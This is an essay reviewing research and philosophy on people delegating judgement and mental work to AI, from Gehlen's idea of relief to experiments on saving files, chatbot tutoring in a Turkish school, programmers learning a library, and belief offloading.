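In *Autonome Artefakte* (2004), Eduard Kaeser describes pupils who handed in work late and blamed a computer crash. At first he treated this like the excuse of a broken pencil, which they felt was unfair. He came to see that they wanted him to judge pupil and computer as a unit and divide the blame between them. He then asks who is responsible for a wrong "system decision" in air traffic control when no individual has plainly failed. It might be the developers, the heads of the computing centres, the airline's executives, the politicians who approved the system, or nobody in particular.

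Kaeser, who cites Gehlen directly, accepts Schmidt's stages as a description but not as a law. He also argues that people can gain as well as lose something by handing over a task. Now that trains and cars have made walking unnecessary for many journeys, people can walk because they want to. This probably doesn't carry over to the benefits office, because the officer, unlike someone choosing to walk, needs his superiors to give him the time and authority to go back to judging cases himself.

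Language models add a new difficulty because an officer can use the same text box to hand over almost any part of her work. *From delegation to moral abdication* (Mühlhoff, 2026) therefore classifies uses by how much judgement people delegate to the model and how much epistemic control they keep, meaning control over the knowledge the model draws on. An officer who has already decided a claim and asks for a plainly worded letter using the file delegates little judgement and knows what the letter is based on. If she asks the model whether the claimant is credible and adopts the answer, she has delegated the judgement itself and can't tell what it is based on.

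Mühlhoff's case studies are automated grading and the termination of contracts in public administration. In both, he argues, the interface and the institutional setting hide how much judgement people have handed over. He holds that delegation risks becoming moral abdication when users lack epistemic control, independent judgement, or the ability to justify a decision and take responsibility for it. In his summary of the article, he refers to cognitive offloading and doesn't mention Gehlen, but he is describing the point at which people relieved of making a choice are also relieved of answering for it.

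The demand for independent judgement looks too strict if it applies to every official in every case. The officer who applied the income limit exercised hardly any judgement, and nobody would accuse him of abdicating. He could state the reason for his decision, and parliament could defend it. It matters more that some identifiable person can give the real reason and stand by it.

A language model makes this harder to check because it produces reasons so easily. *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, an article on administrative law, examines when an authority may use generated text to meet its legal duty to give reasons, and it stresses that officials must be able to oversee the system effectively. If an officer refuses a claim on a model's suggestion and then has the model write the grounds, those grounds might be legally sound, but a court will be reviewing reasons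 that played no part in the officer's decision.

Private users delegate in the same way. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), a model's answer about a job offer or a moral dilemma often replaces the user's reasoning instead of informing it. Many such decisions can add up to social norms and then return to the models as training data. Gehlen thought institutions began in much the same way, when repeated conduct became fixed without anyone planning it. But people who follow a custom can usually see their neighbours following it too, while someone who consults a model alone may not realise that thousands of others have received the same advice.

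Delegating actions to machines may also weaken people's sense of moral responsibility and increase dishonesty, according to research cited in *Need or Reputation?* (2026), a study of language models as gatekeepers. *The Erosion of Subjectivity* (Hrechukha, Pavlenko and Butko, 2026), which doesn't cite Gehlen, recommends "friction-by-design", or building systems that still require people to do some of the interpreting. In the benefits office, the software could hide the score until the officer had written down her own view. That would add a few minutes to each claim, reducing the time savings for which the agency bought the system.

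## Cognitive offloading to AI: what experiments and observation show

In his 2025 paper, De Stefano calls Gehlen the most eminent theorist of relief, but he follows Alsberg in asking what happens to an ability after a tool takes it over. He distinguishes offloading, in which a person uses an aid but still does part of the mental task and can usually go back to doing all of it, from substitution, in which the person no longer performs the function at all. A student who asks a chatbot to check a draft is offloading, while one who asks it to write the essay is substituting. De Stefano also adopts Fasoli, Cassinadri and Ienca's distinction between a temporary drop in performance and a lasting loss of capacity. A driver who follows a navigation system may not learn today's route, but after years of this she may be worse at finding her way anywhere.

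He suggests that the two distinctions line up, with substitution leading to lasting loss, but they match only loosely. An accountant may use a calculator for all her sums for decades and still be able to add. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, also uses the calculator to show why the user's history matters. An adult who knows arithmetic keeps the skill when using a calculator, but a child who hasn't learned to add can use one to avoid learning. Both losing a skill and never acquiring it count as deskilling, but they need different evidence.

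### The psychologists' definition

Psychologists call much of this cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as physical action that changes what information a person must process to do a task, "so as to reduce cognitive demand". Its examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment.

The reminder would also be relief in Gehlen's sense, since the person no longer has to keep the appointment in mind. But Gehlen's term also covers habits and institutions, and he claims that the freed capacity serves higher tasks. Risko and Gilbert's definition does not address how the freed capacity is used.

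Their framework, unlike Gehlen's, explains when people choose to offload. The choice depends partly on how good people think their own memory or reasoning is. These judgements can be wrong, according to Neuroscience News' summary, *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*. Someone may therefore hand over a task she could have done well, or keep one she does badly.

Some experiments on offloading measure whether an aid frees capacity, and others measure what people lose by using it. Both kinds bear on Gehlen's principle, although nobody designed them to test it.

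### Saving a file

Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone's *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015) tested whether saving one file helps people remember the next. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, twenty students opened pairs of computer files, each listing ten common nouns. They studied file A and then file B for 20 seconds each, then wrote down what they remembered of B, followed by A. On half the trials they saved file A to a folder before opening B, and on the other half they just closed it. They remembered more of file B when they had saved file A.

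A second experiment with 48 students gave the same result, except that saving made no difference when the experimenters warned that the file might not be there later. *Saving information to computer frees your mind to learn new material* (Jarrett, 2015) reports that saving also made no difference when the first list had only two words. Both exceptions fit the idea that students stop holding on to a list once they trust the computer to keep it, just as Gehlen's full granary reassures only people who believe the grain will still be there.

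The effects were large, between 0.72 and 0.93 standard deviations, but each rested on only 20 to 24 people in the key condition. In *Saving-enhanced memory in the real world*, Flusberg and Ramos (2018) repeated the experiment on paper with 50 students, who put the first list either in a folder or through a shredder. On average, they recalled 3.89 words of the second list after saving and 3.29 after shredding, a medium-sized effect of 0.47. This result also counts against a rival explanation raised by Storm and Stone, that saving might mark a break between the lists and so make students confuse them less. Shredding a page marks a break at least as clearly, yet students remembered less after doing it.

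So an aid can free capacity, at least for a minute or so and for lists of nouns. *Saving-enhanced performance* (2019) extends the benefit to other demanding tasks that follow the saving. Gehlen's further claim, about what people do with the freed capacity, remains open because the researchers in all these experiments chose what the students did next. Students who had saved file A used their spare memory on file B because that was the task they were given. A test of his claim would have to let people choose what to do after saving and record what they chose.

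Lindauer (2026), in *To Offload or Not to Offload*, makes Gehlen's claim about AI without mentioning him. He argues that people who hand draining, low-value tasks to AI can attend to complex, creative or strategic ones. His examples include software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. That must save the doctor some typing, but, as in the benefits office, the time saved may not go to her patients.

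### A school in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), reports the largest experiment here on the harms of relief. The experiment involved nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the details. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Only the practice differed between classes. Some had their books and notes, some also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a tutoring version. The researchers gave the tutor the correct solutions and the teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructed it to offer hints instead of answers.

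Pupils without AI scored about 28 out of 100 on the practice problems. The ordinary chatbot raised that by 48%, to about 42, and the tutor raised it by 127%, to about 65. On the exam, pupils without AI scored about 32. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower, about 27, a difference of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as pupils without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

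The chatbot's mistakes do not seem to be the main reason it harmed learning. When asked for the answer ten times on each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Pupils did much worse in practice on problems where it erred more often, but there was little sign that they did worse on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main trouble was pupils using the chatbot as a "crutch", and the most common message was a request for the answer. Today's more accurate models could therefore still do harm, because pupils could rely on them even more.

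In this experiment, the pupils took the exam within the same 90 minutes as the practice. The result shows that they learned less that day. It can't show that they lost a skill they already had, or how they would have done a year later. De Stefano nonetheless calls the experiment a textbook case of better performance now and diminished ability in the long term.

Other trials show that AI can help people learn. The SCALE Initiative's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* reports two in which using AI in live, chat-based mathematics tutoring improved pupils' results. In one, a human tutor reviewed the AI's replies. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, reports that pupils with AI support worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. The gains on a delayed test were only marginally significant, and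 they appeared when pupils also had to master one kind of question before moving on. These findings are consistent with the Turkish result, because the helpful systems leave pupils work that the ordinary chatbot in Turkey would do for them.

### Programmers and their errors

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar test with adults. The participants were 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. All had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

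InfoQ (2026) reports that the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, much larger than in Turkey, though with 26 people in each group the estimate is rough. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which may be due to chance, so on average they learned less and saved hardly any time. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes dealing with the assistant, which partly explains the small saving.

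Shen and Tamkin attribute the difference to how many errors the programmers ran into. The median programmer without AI had to fix three, while the median programmer with AI ran into only one. The quiz gap was widest on debugging questions. This resembles Gehlen's example of the key in the lock, because a programmer whose assistant supplies code that works the first time misses what errors would teach, just as someone whose key turns the first time learns nothing about the lock.

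Screen recordings showed that people used the same assistant in different ways. Four programmers had it write everything and averaged 39% on the quiz. Four others repeatedly asked it to find and fix their bugs, and they scored lowest, at 24%, although they also took the longest. Seven asked only about concepts and solved their own errors, averaging 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. Two had the assistant write the code but then questioned it until they understood, and they scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own way of working, so the more curious or capable may have asked better questions. Still, the pattern suggests that whether programmers correct the code themselves matters more than whether they type it.

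The programmers worked for a flat fee, under instructions to be quick, on a library they might never need again. Someone who has to maintain the code next month has more reason to understand it. The study also used a chat assistant, whereas programmers now often use agents that complete a whole task on their own. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because the user no longer has to work out what to ask, but they leave this for future studies. Agents would probably also save far more time than the chat assistant did, which could make them more attractive to an employer even if the programmer learned less.

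### Skills people already had

Neither experiment covers people who had mastered a skill before AI arrived. Some of the better evidence on them comes from a Polish study of endoscopists by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), summarised in *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026). These doctors had routinely used an AI system to assist with colonoscopies. When they then examined patients without it, they did substantially worse than they had before it was introduced.

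The evidence comes from real patients and a system in clinical use, which is an advantage over laboratory experiments. But the study compares earlier examinations with later ones, and doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI. Workloads or patients may have changed between the two periods. Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on the system become less motivated, less focused and less responsible in their decisions. An inattentive doctor can start paying attention again without the retraining needed by one who has forgotten what a growth looks like. Testing the same doctors after some months without AI would help distinguish inattention from lost skill.

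Surveys reach many more people than the experiments but provide less conclusive evidence. Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more showed less critical thinking. Younger participants relied on the tools more and scored lower. A survey taken once can't show whether AI use caused the lower scores, although Chalkidis and Søgaard write of a negative "impact". People who dislike hard thinking may be quicker to use AI, and age or education may influence both AI use and critical thinking.

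Surveys that ask people to judge themselves have a further weakness, because people don't reliably notice what they lose through relief. The Turkish pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam without noticing that they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better when they hadn't. The programmers were more perceptive. Those with AI rated their learning lower than those without it did, and some said they had been lazy.

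### The notebook and the mind

All these tests measure how people perform once the tool is taken away. The philosopher Andy Clark's work gives a reason to object to this. In 1998 he and David Chalmers argued that a process outside the head is part of thinking if it would count as thinking had it happened inside the head. In their best-known example, a man with Alzheimer's disease relies on a notebook, which they consider part of his memory. On this view, testing him without the notebook would be like testing someone else after removing part of their brain. Clark discussed generative AI in a 2025 article. If he is right, a programmer who uses an AI assistant may have become part of a more capable whole, and her skill may now lie elsewhere.

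There is some evidence of such a move. According to Chalkidis and Søgaard, a survey of more than 300 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues (2025) found that critical thinking with AI shifts towards writing requests, checking facts and fitting the answer to its purpose. De Stefano himself describes a student who puts a position to a model, receives objections and revises it over several rounds. She may become better at arguing this way than by writing alone.

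De Stefano replies that if person and tool form one system, it is hard to say what the person has handed over, and so whether she has lost anything. According to De Stefano, Clark also considers it unresolved where to draw the line between impoverished thinking and mere laziness. But a researcher who accepts Clark's view that the notebook is part of the man's mind can still record what he remembers with and without it. Clark's view instead casts doubt on whether the score without the tool matters.

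Whether losing a skill to a tool matters depends on what the person still has to do. Losing mental arithmetic matters little to an accountant while calculators are reliable and within reach, but losing a skill matters more when someone needs it to check the tool's work. In a trial by Wiles and colleagues with almost 1,000 management consultants, those with AI did better at data science tasks, but they were worse at answering technical questions and at recognising the AI's limits, and they trusted it more.

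### From memory aids to beliefs

Unlike a saved file, which contains words the student has already read, a language model can supply opinions that its user never had. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) define belief offloading as letting an AI system form or maintain one's beliefs. They set three conditions: the person adopts the belief at least partly because of the system's output, she reasons or acts on it, and it continues to guide her afterwards.

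Guingrich and colleagues imagine a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a model where to buy groceries. It recommends Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. She keeps shopping there and gradually comes to see herself as the sort of person who shops at Waitrose, although on her own she might have chosen the cheaper Aldi. Someone who saves a number in a phone knows it is stored there, but the newcomer may regard her preference as entirely her own. Their test allows for this because it depends on where the belief came from, not how it feels.

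This is closer to Gehlen's institutions than to the psychologists' memory aids, because it settles what a person is to do and then goes unnoticed. It is also less specific to AI than it sounds, since a neighbour could have recommended Waitrose too. Guingrich and colleagues answer that a neighbour passes on a belief she holds, while a model generates one, but the newcomer ends up in the same shop either way. Their point about scale is stronger. Neighbours disagree with one another, whereas millions of people consult the same few models, so a single update could shift many of their beliefs in one direction.

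So far, Guingrich and colleagues have offered a definition with examples but no experiment of their own. One would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could ask newcomers what they value in a shop, have a model recommend different shops to them at random, and check six months later where they buy their food and what reasons they give.
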